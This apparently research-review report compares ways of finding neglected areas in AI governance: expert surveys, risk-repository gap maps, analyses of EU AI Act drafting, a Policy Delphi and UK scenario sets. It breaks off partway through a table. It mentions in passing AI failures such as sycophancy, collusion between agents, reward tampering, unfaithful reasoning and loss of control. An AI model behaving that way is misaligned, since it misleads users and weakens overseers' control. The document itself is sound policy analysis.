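Leaving these areas unscored was defensible, since an average of one or two opinions means little. The organisers had also invited 45 more experts in February 2025 in categories with few answers, but five categories still went entirely unscored. O'Brien and colleagues say that responses were uneven across categories even though their invitations were roughly balanced. They suspect that the many machine-learning academics in the sample skewed the answers towards topics popular in their field.

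Fairness and privacy are absent because hardly anyone who answered this survey rated them. Both have large literatures, so their absence is not evidence that researchers everywhere neglect them. Readers could mistake a missing score for a low one. Tests of automated AI research, which measure whether a model can improve AI by itself, might have ranked very high if scored, since the other three areas in their category came second, third and fifth. The privacy area on inferring sensitive facts from harmless data is closely related to the problem that Zable and Verhulst's participants identified in the case of Taiwan's traffic lights.

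A high score is not evidence of neglect either, because the organisers did not ask how many people already work on an area or how much money it receives. The tractability question refers to *additional* spending, so some raters may have marked down fields they considered crowded, but the organisers did not ask them to.

O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe tests for dangerous capabilities as underfunded relative to their importance. Their direct evidence from the survey is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured this work named a lack of money for top talent as the main bottleneck. They also report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had made $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. The field may still have been short of money, but a count of budgets and staff would be much better evidence. Even counting how often papers and laws mention each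 subject would roughly show how much attention it gets.

The list also has a gap on reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. It was complete by December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 and similar releases drew attention to these models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the models had already created new safety and security problems by the time the paper was published in May 2025. They propose a survey that stays open and changes continuously. That would help with new areas, although each would still need enough raters to get a score.

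### Four hundred questions from four scenarios

The same month, two members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a list of about 400 questions without surveying anyone. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, started from four scenarios for how governments might respond to increasingly powerful AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually use them.
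- **US National Project:** the American government races to build AI far beyond human ability and to control its development everywhere.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** rival countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

For each scenario, Barnett and Scher asked what would have to be true for it to work, what the main difficulties were, how to reduce them and what a successful ending would look like. The answers led to narrower questions. They listed seven ways the national project could fail, beginning with China overtaking the United States. To avoid that failure, officials would need to know how far ahead the United States was. To measure that lead, they would need to know about Chinese chip production, smuggling and the theft of American models.

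The method can also lead researchers to question an accepted goal. In the IAPS survey, protecting model weights scored 4.50 for importance, and better protection was described as an improvement. In the sabotage scenario, security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher therefore ask whether some security could be harmful. A specialist rating a list of security measures would have little reason to ask this.

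Other questions are about whether anyone could carry out a plan, such as whether an American president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow. Barnett and Scher label many questions as best suited to people inside government or AI companies, which helps with questions that lack resources because it identifies who would have to do the work. They offer less help with priorities, since they mark about 40% of the list, roughly 160 questions, as especially important and don't score them.

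The list is also narrow in that it focuses on extreme harms. Barnett and Scher believe the current path has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, including human extinction. They judge each scenario by four dangers: loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule or other lasting harmful conditions. Less extreme harms appear mainly where they affect one of these. They briefly mention the disruption of work as something society could adapt to during a long halt, and they discuss privacy mostly as a constraint on monitoring. Discrimination and companion chatbots are absent.

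All four scenarios also share assumptions, which Barnett and Scher set out in an appendix. One is that making advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend is a hard technical problem. If it turned out to be fairly easy, questions about who owns the systems and who shares in the gains would probably deserve much more space. Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt and devote most attention to it. Some of their questions are more useful for a campaign than for an inquiry, such as how to convince decision-makers that an off switch is a good idea.

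The two lists agree on at least one priority. Forecasting new abilities came first in the IAPS survey, and Barnett and Scher mark forecasting AI capabilities as especially important and relevant to all four scenarios. They also repeatedly discuss automated AI research, the subject of one of the areas that IAPS had to drop. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists were not independent. O'Brien and colleagues thank Barnett for contributing to their survey.

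## Counting which AI risks papers and laws mention

The IAPS survey could not show which research areas were neglected, because it had no question about how much work each area already gets. Gap mapping is a way to estimate this with little effort. Researchers list categories, then record which ones each document in a collection mentions, a step called coding. If they put risks in the rows of a table and economic sectors in the columns, each cell holds the number of documents about that risk in that sector, and low numbers indicate possible gaps.

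Much of this work uses the same list of AI risks, the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and other institutions first released in August 2024.

### How the list was made

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected frameworks in which other people had classified AI risks, rather than trying to think of risks themselves. Their searches produced 17,288 records, which software ranked by likely relevance, and they stopped after screening 7,945. The first ranking model put one of four papers they already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue, and they found it only after switching to a second model. Of the first 43 documents, 21 came from the database search and 22 from following citations and asking experts.

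The team has since added 31 documents that people recommended. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, up from 777 risks in 2024. The researchers copied each risk as its authors had presented it, then sorted the risks in two ways. For each, they started from a published classification and changed it wherever the risks didn't fit.

One classification sorts risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Frameworks attribute 38% of risks to humans and 42% to AI systems, and the rest are mixed or unclear. They place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it.

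That 13% doesn't show how often frameworks discuss internal deployment. Slattery and colleagues treat a system as deployed once end users have it, rather than just its developers. If a company uses an unreleased model for its own work, the resulting risks would probably count as pre-deployment, along with coding errors and poor training data. To count mentions of internal deployment, someone would have to go back to the individual entries.

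The other classification is by type of harm. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains. Frameworks cover 8 of them on average, with a range from 1 to 20. The average has hardly changed since the first version, when Slattery put it at 34% of 23 subdomains in *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024).

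More than 75% of the documents discuss AI system safety, and more than 75% discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% mention multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI agents or failures that spread from one to another, and only 3%, or two documents, mention AI welfare, which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. The higher figures are for whole domains, while multi-agent risks and AI welfare are subdomains of AI system safety, so a count by the seven domains alone would not have shown these gaps.

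The 2024 list had no subdomain for multi-agent risks. The team later added one as the 24th subdomain, and the database now includes a 2025 report on these risks.

### What American federal documents cover

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) coded more than 950 of these documents against the Repository's list. The current map covers over 1,000.

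A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the coding. The team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. In the current version, the model gives a document a score of 1 if it does not mention a risk and 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. A document gets a 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

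Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed the scores of 684 American federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. These are some of the highest and lowest counts, with one from the middle:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
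| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing) | 251 | 41 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

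The last column helps distinguish kinds of blind spot. Multi-agent risks look sidelined in federal policy, since researchers discuss them but the documents rarely do. Unsafe racing between developers looks closer to an unresourced question, because 251 documents mention it but only 41 include measures to address it. This is only a rough guide, since a document may mention a risk in passing while another contains the measures.

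Coverage of economic sectors was just as uneven. National security appeared in 415 documents, public administration in 392, health care and social assistance in 170, and finance and insurance in 93. Accommodation and food services appeared in only 33. Administrative and support services appeared in 36, but none of those documents described in any detail how to govern AI in that sector.

To judge whether these numbers were low, Hung and colleagues used the Delphi survey of 272 experts, who had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. They converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

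divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

If experts rate finance 5 for some risk and 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest overall divergence of any sector. Its median rating was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. When the researchers also accounted for how much detail the documents gave, finance and health care had the two largest divergences.

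The subtraction mixes two kinds of quantity. A rating of 5 does not mean that every document on the risk should name finance, so most results are positive whatever the government does. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank sectors. They also square each sector's 24 divergences before averaging. Squaring removes any minus signs, so unusually heavy coverage of a risk could raise a sector's score just as thin coverage does.

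### Errors in the coding

Six documents may be enough to choose between models, but they are far too few to measure how often the chosen model is wrong about a topic that appears in 1% of the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* page describes a systematic validation study as still under way.

The "governance failure" row is doubtful, and it would be safest to ignore it. An earlier version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model handled the category too poorly for its high count to be reliable. The category is meant for documents about how rules and oversight might fail, and the scoring rubric excludes those that only describe ordinary governance. But it still came second in the federal documents, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page says the model tends to overestimate coverage in texts that use the language of governance.

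Two similar projects on company reports measured how closely models agreed with people. *Unmitigated?* (2026) searched documents from the world's largest companies for the Repository's 24 risks. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model and the human coders scored between 0.64 and 0.88 on whether a passage mentioned any AI risk, while the humans scored only 0.43 to 0.72 with each other. However, a person reviewed the model's evidence to decide which specific risks a company had acknowledged.

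That check seems wise in light of *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which measured overlap as the number of labels the model and human shared, divided by the number either used. The average was 0.73 for broad types of mention but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. All 40 passages the model marked as describing harm were wrongly marked. Language models may therefore be about as good as people at noticing that a text discusses AI risk, but much less dependable at identifying the specific risk, which a gap map requires. Neither project tested the coding of laws, so the governance map could be better or worse.

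### What ethics and safety papers leave to each other

Gap maps can also compare research fields. People who work on AI ethics often disagree with people who work on AI safety about which risks deserve money and attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers from the two fields, collected up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two largest conferences. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier dataset and from the work of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

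Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks, once from its own field's list and once from the two lists combined. Using the combined list showed where ethics papers dealt with safety risks and where safety papers dealt with ethics risks.

Safety papers had little or nothing on algorithms that manage workers, automated decisions that can't be appealed, data collection without consent, or the unequal effects of environmental damage. Ethics papers had equally little on collusion between AI agents, systems that improve themselves, tampering with the reward signals a system learns from, or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

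The two researchers recommend collaboration on problems that both fields already study, and they describe seven:

- explaining how models work
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- poor transparency about data
- changes in data after training
- malicious use

Benchmarks seem a promising place to start. Ethics researchers want tests that measure fairness properly, and safety researchers want tests that measure robustness and dangerous abilities. Both groups struggle with unsuitable metrics and with test questions that leak into training data.

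Choosing problems common to both fields could miss questions that combine a problem from each. The safety list includes sycophancy, and the ethics list includes emotional over-reliance on AI. A companion chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager involves both, but the combination is not among the seven chosen problems. OpenAI had a similar gap in 2025, when it tested for neither problem before releasing a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

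The lists of what each field omits are tentative. One person did the coding, and an abstract may not mention a risk that the paper discusses at length. The ethics collection left out other journals and conferences, including those on law and philosophy. The safety collection left out papers on specific applications, such as electricity grids, as well as blog posts, where safety researchers often discuss their newest work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields has grown more alike over time, as the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same.

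### When a rare topic is a neglected one

A low count for a sector such as finance may be harmless. AGORA usually excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and banks and hospitals already operate under many such laws. Fraud laws, for example, still apply when the fraudster uses a chatbot. Hung and colleagues accept that existing rules may cover much of the apparent gap, although they think AI could bring problems those rules miss, such as decisions that nobody can explain. Somebody would have to read the banking and health rules to find out, and the map only indicates that this might be worth doing.

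Emotional dependence on AI, including companion chatbots, falls under "overreliance and unsafe use", which 82 federal documents mention. The same row includes people who trust an AI's bad advice in a medical emergency, so readers can't tell how many of the 82 documents concern companion chatbots. The count also leaves out state laws, though states have done much of the legislating on this subject. The row is therefore little help in judging whether the problem is neglected.

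Some topics are rarely mentioned because they are new. The federal documents go back to 2020, when few legislators had reason to think about groups of AI agents, and some of the bills took more than a year to pass, one of them 664 days. Counting the documents by year would help distinguish topics that are slowly gaining attention from those that nobody is taking up. Coders will also misclassify some documents if they rely on words alone. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

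A topic may also be rare because it doesn't matter much. Someone who is sure that no AI system can have interests will think zero is the right number of federal documents on AI welfare. The Repository can't settle such disputes, because it doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. For multi-agent risks, some of that evidence exists elsewhere. The Delphi experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to these risks, and raters in the IAPS survey gave high scores to all six research areas on interacting agents. Multi-agent risks are therefore probably the best-supported gap in these maps, although both groups of experts gave opinions, not measurements.

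None of these checks helps with a risk that has no row. The Repository was compiled from existing frameworks, so it can't contain a risk that all of them omit. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that were not in English and those about a single sector, place or category of risk, so a new risk described in its own paper will usually be missing until somebody includes it in a broader framework. Even a known problem may lack an obvious row. The navigation company in Taiwan inferred protected data when it worked out the government's traffic-light timings, but the closest subdomain is mainly about private information on individuals.

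The latest additions to the Repository are hard to interpret for the same reason. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories in December 2025, yet the list still has 24 subdomains. The list may be nearly complete, but it is also possible that the people who write new frameworks have read the old ones, or that coders tend to fit new risks into existing subdomains.

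The best argument for these counts is that other people can check and repeat them. The Repository's database is public and records the page each risk came from, so a critic can dispute a single entry. Updates also take little work. The Repository team reviews suggested documents twice a year, and Hung and colleagues answered a new question by combining two existing datasets.

Repeating the count also makes some errors less serious. If the model overcounts governance failure by a similar amount every year, a rise in the count still suggests a real increase, provided the team recodes the old documents whenever it changes the model or its instructions. If the number of federal documents on multi-agent risks went from 9 to 90 in two years, coding errors would be unlikely to explain the rise.

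## The EU AI Act's first draft and an expert panel on what came after

Negotiators added rules for general-purpose AI models to the European Union's AI Act in the three years between its first draft and the final law. The dates of those additions give some evidence on whether the original drafters overlooked these models or put off regulating them.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the draft, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, on 21 April 2021. Article 1 lists the draft's subjects as banned practices, high-risk systems, and transparency for systems that interact with people, read their emotions or generate content. It has no category for models that can do many different things.

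### A law built on intended purpose

Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems, which the Commission defined by their use. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) reproduces the list, which includes software for grading students, screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and examining asylum applications. A system's "intended purpose" was the use its provider stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

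The idea comes from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer has to meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. This works well as long as the manufacturer knows where the fabric will go.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released ten months before the draft, had no particular purpose that could be checked against the high-risk list. The draft also required testing only for a system's intended purpose, so a developer with no purpose in mind had nothing to test against. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of technology, illustrates this with an image recognition system that can spot both skin cancer and potholes. The developer could test that system for both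 purposes, but a language model may have hundreds, many of which customers invent after its release.

The draft also left unclear who had to comply. Suppose a small firm adapts a language model to help judges research the law, a use on the high-risk list. The firm might have to show that the training data met the Act's requirements, although only the model's developer knows what the data were. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, warned that small businesses could find this too difficult or even impossible, yet would still be fully responsible for any damage.

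Boine and Rolnick attribute the draft's structure to path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions shaped later ones. The Commission had set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020, four months before GPT-3 came out. Much of the public debate at the time was about bias in software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, one of the few concrete harms the white paper described.

### How the rules were added

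The Commission heard about the gap within four months, when researchers from Cambridge and Valencia answered its public consultation on 10 August 2021. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 and DeepMind's MuZero, asked whether the developer or the downstream company had to comply, and urged the Commission to settle the matter "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also noticed that the draft's eight high-risk areas did not seem to cover digital assistants that give medical, legal or financial advice, which many people now get from chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated six days earlier, also used GPT-3 as an example, citing its bias against Muslims.

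The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, at first took the opposite approach. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). Under a new Article 52a, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose in the law's sense, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any duties.

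France then took over the presidency and reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes a 13 May 2022 text that deleted Article 52a and imposed duties on general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk ones. That same month, the Future of Life Institute proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse and undergo an outside assessment before putting a system on the market. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a 25 October letter in which ten civil society groups asked for duties on developers.

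OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council announced its common position in a press release, *Council of EU* (2022). Under that position, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had consulted people, assessed the impact and specified how in a further legal act.

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with provisions for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. These rules were still disputed late that year. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach to foundation models that Spain, then holding the presidency, had proposed shortly before the last round of talks.

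The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023, and the final Act is dated 13 June 2024. Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of the agreed text, shows how the Act avoids the problem of purpose. A general-purpose model is classed as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may qualify.

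### Who saw the gap before ChatGPT

The Council's texts show that governments had discussed general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release, and that France proposed to regulate it six months before the release. This contradicts Boine and Rolnick, who write that European policymakers realised there was a significant gap after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT may well still explain why Parliament wanted stricter rules.

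By November 2021, the Council was aware of the question, but it was still a blind spot because governments had left it without rules. Some would consider that reasonable. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, later objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", since the same model can draft a birthday card or assess an asylum claim and only the second use is dangerous. The counterargument is that a flaw in one model can spread to hundreds of products, and the companies that make them may be unable to find or fix it.

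From May 2022 the question looked more like an unresourced one. It was on the agenda, but even the Council's common position postponed the requirements.

The Commission's drafters are harder to judge. GPT-3 was public by the time they finished, and path dependence could have led to either kind of failure. A team that carries over the structure of a white paper may never ask whether a new technology fits that structure, or may ask and decide that it's too late to restructure the law.

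There is little sign that a foresight exercise found the gap. The nearest candidate is the submission by Clarke and colleagues, who study the long-term effects of AI. One of them, Jess Whittlestone, had helped devise the "canaries" method for spotting early warnings. But the submission was an ordinary consultation response that cited no horizon scan, expert panel or scenario, and its two examples were existing systems. In the note on its compromise text, Slovenia credits eight working-party meetings, several workshops and written comments from 18 member states.

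A stress test might have found the gap sooner. Officials could have asked in 2020 how a law based on intended purpose would perform if a few companies each supplied one model for hundreds of products. Taking GPT-3 seriously would have been enough to raise that question, even without predicting ChatGPT. Clarke and colleagues wanted this kind of work to continue after the law passed, and asked for people with horizon-scanning expertise on the board that would advise on the law.

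### The rules in late 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

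An amending law has postponed the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 draft to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU is therefore enforcing rules on the models that the draft left out before it enforces most of the rules on the systems that the draft was written for.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. 高 reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission has, however, opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. Clarke and colleagues had asked for similar channels five years earlier.

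### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

An expert panel had named enforcement staff as a priority in 2024, just as the Act was becoming law. Its organisers used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that the information scientist Murray Turoff described in 1970. Organisers of an ordinary Delphi usually hope that the experts will converge, which makes sense when a question has a right answer. But whether Europe should regulate computer chips is partly a matter of values, and a group average would hide why people differ. Organisers of a Policy Delphi therefore recruit people with different views, ask how desirable and how likely each option is, collect the arguments, and treat any split in the panel as a finding.

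Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels and then invited 203 experts to take part. Twenty-two answered the first round in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 people in all: ten from NGOs and think tanks, nine academics, seven policymakers from the Commission and Parliament, and three from industry.

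Contrary to normal practice, the organisers gave second-round participants only general findings from the first round and let new people join. They did this because they wanted as many perspectives as possible and had received too much text to send back. Nobody had to respond to another participant's objection or explain why they still disagreed, so the exercise resembles two linked surveys more than a structured argument.

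In the first round, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 5, once for probability and once for desirability. These are the average ratings:

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful, well-resourced enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
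| The Act's risk-based approach stays appropriate as general-purpose AI improves | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Strong global governance of AI exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU creates new ways for citizens to take part, such as panels | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Governments severely restrict larger models for safety reasons | 2.68 | 3.33 |
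| EU regulation drives companies and skilled workers elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the main pattern a desirability-probability gap. The panel rated all six policy developments in the table as more desirable than probable, and expected regulatory gaps that hardly anyone wanted. It most wanted global governance and citizen participation and thought both rather unlikely, though their average probability ratings were only just below the neutral score of 3. Severe restrictions on large models were the least popular of the six and also the least likely, so the developments the panel most wanted were not the ones it thought least likely.

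A large difference between the two ratings may point to a question that lacks resources. Experts know about citizen participation and want it, for example, but don't expect anybody to provide it. The difference can't reveal questions the organisers hadn't thought of, because they wrote the statements that the experts rated.

### Enforcement against scope

In the second round, 18 people rated six factors for keeping the Act useful as AI changes. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities averaged 4.44, and 12 of the 18 gave it the maximum score. Updating the law through secondary legislation came next, at 3.94. The risk-based approach and a technology-neutral definition of AI, which avoids tying the law to particular techniques, both scored 3.61. Industry standards scored 3.56. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision before complying in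 full, came last at 3.39.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the Act's future depends more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The AI Office's small evaluation unit and the delays in setting up national authorities give some reason to agree. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) also supports this view. It describes a separate workshop with 21 experts, which found that Europe's competitiveness would depend more on institutional capacity than on the speed of technology. The two findings may not be independent, since both groups drew on European AI policy circles. Readers can't check for overlap because the Delphi panel is anonymous.

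The history of general-purpose AI suggests a limit to this conclusion. If Slovenia's text had become law, developers would have had no duties merely for selling a general-purpose model, so even an AI Office with a thousand inspectors would have had no such duties to enforce. Scope mattered a great deal in 2021 and 2022, but the panel answered after negotiators had settled it, when staffing was more urgent. Participants could also give full marks to resources without lowering their marks for anything else, and few people who care about a law will say that its enforcers need less money.

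The panel also chose up to three gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. Twelve of 22 people picked the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies. The environmental footprint of AI got only two votes, as did unclear liability between providers and users of general-purpose systems, a problem close to the one Clarke and colleagues raised in 2021. Questions that nobody had anticipated were more likely to turn up in answers to the open question about other gaps and risks. The paper quotes only selected comments from the survey because there was too much text to reproduce in full.

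Ojanen and colleagues judge the method valuable, particularly because rating desirability and probability separately can expose obstacles to a policy. They found more agreement than they had expected. Some of it may come from their measure, which adds neighbouring scores together. On severe restrictions for large models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus. The written comments revealed disagreement better. People who gave similar scores for the overall risk of AI were divided between those worried about near- or medium-term harm to society and those worried about long-term human survival.

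They concede that having few industry respondents may have made the panel more confident in formal regulation. They think this bias matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. That seems too generous, since a company that wants clear rules may still oppose a well-funded inspector.

### What the Act leaves to other laws

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for gaps by writing scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. "Take-off" gives a concrete example of the internal deployment problem: a leading company keeps its newest model for internal use and skips time-consuming safety work. In "Plateau", progress has largely stalled by late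 2026, which has not happened. Scenarios don't have to come true, but officials now have less reason to test plans against this one.

CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* argues that many of the risks and opportunities it identifies fall outside the AI Act, including defence, labour market disruption, the environment and concentration of power. All four subjects had already appeared in some form in the 2024 Delphi questionnaire or in the negotiations on the Act. CFG's advisers also included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the 2021 submission with Clarke, so the scenarios are not an entirely separate source of ideas.

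One could reply that a single law need not cover everything. In 2021, the governments justified excluding defence on the legal grounds that national security is each member state's own responsibility under the EU treaties and that international law is a better framework for military AI. To address concentration of power, the Delphi panel mostly favoured remedies outside the Act, such as public computing infrastructure (4.42 out of 5) and stricter competition rules (4.32). Clarke and colleagues, who wanted a broader Act, accepted that regulation is not always the best tool for long-term problems. CFG itself asks for governance across several domains rather than a single larger law.

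The reply holds only where another law or office actually covers the subject. Calling international law the better framework for military AI does not create any rules for it. The Act covers part of employment, which may give the false impression that the rest is covered too. The 2021 draft already listed software used to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss workers as high-risk, so it would have helped an applicant rejected by a biased program, but it had nothing comparable for someone whose occupation disappears. An official could check CFG's four subjects by listing which law applies to each and who enforces it, then looking into any subject without an entry.

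## The UK government's AI scenarios of 2023 and their replacement in 2026

The British government has written two sets of AI scenarios suitable for stress tests. Officials drafted GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023 and replaced it in June 2026 with GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Each contains five scenarios for 2030 that any department can use. Every scenario is scored on a few common scales, so readers can check which futures each set leaves out and whether the second covers what the first missed.

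### From 32 combinations to five

The first team consulted more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government. It collected 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes:

| Critical uncertainty | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with people overseeing AI's responses | AI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
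| Access | A few big companies control the models | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and people run models locally |
| Safety | Safety work lags behind, but AI runs some critical systems anyway | Safety measures keep pace, and researchers can interpret the models |
| Use | Few attractive products and a distrustful public | AI is part of daily life and business |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

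Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. This technique, called morphological analysis, is quick because one judgement can remove many combinations. If the team decides that wide access and high safety can't occur together, 8 of the 32 combinations disappear, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. If that judgement is mistaken, it can wrongly remove all eight.

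Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help the team choose five that were diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science published examples of outcomes that the experts thought fitted together well, but not the 13 combinations or the pairs it ruled out. Outsiders therefore can't search the rejected combinations for good ideas, as they can with the rejected Antarctic science questions.

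The five scenarios were:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** in the late 2020s, open-source developers release autonomous agents that speed up science but also cause accidents and help attackers.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** big companies' specialised systems automate many jobs, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** many suppliers, some of them authoritarian states, offer moderately capable systems, and the authorities can't keep up with fraud and other misuse.
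- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** a company releases what it calls artificial general intelligence. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but experts doubt that anyone can evaluate it fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slow, investors move on and most people are indifferent.

### Finding the holes

GO-Science gave each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

| Scenario (2023) | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
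|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An official can use this table to look for futures that the set omits. The procedure is to take two columns at a time, treat 1 and 2 as low and 4 and 5 as high, and see which of the four possible combinations have no scenario. Five columns make only ten pairs, so this takes a few minutes. For access and safety, the result is:

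| | Low safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|
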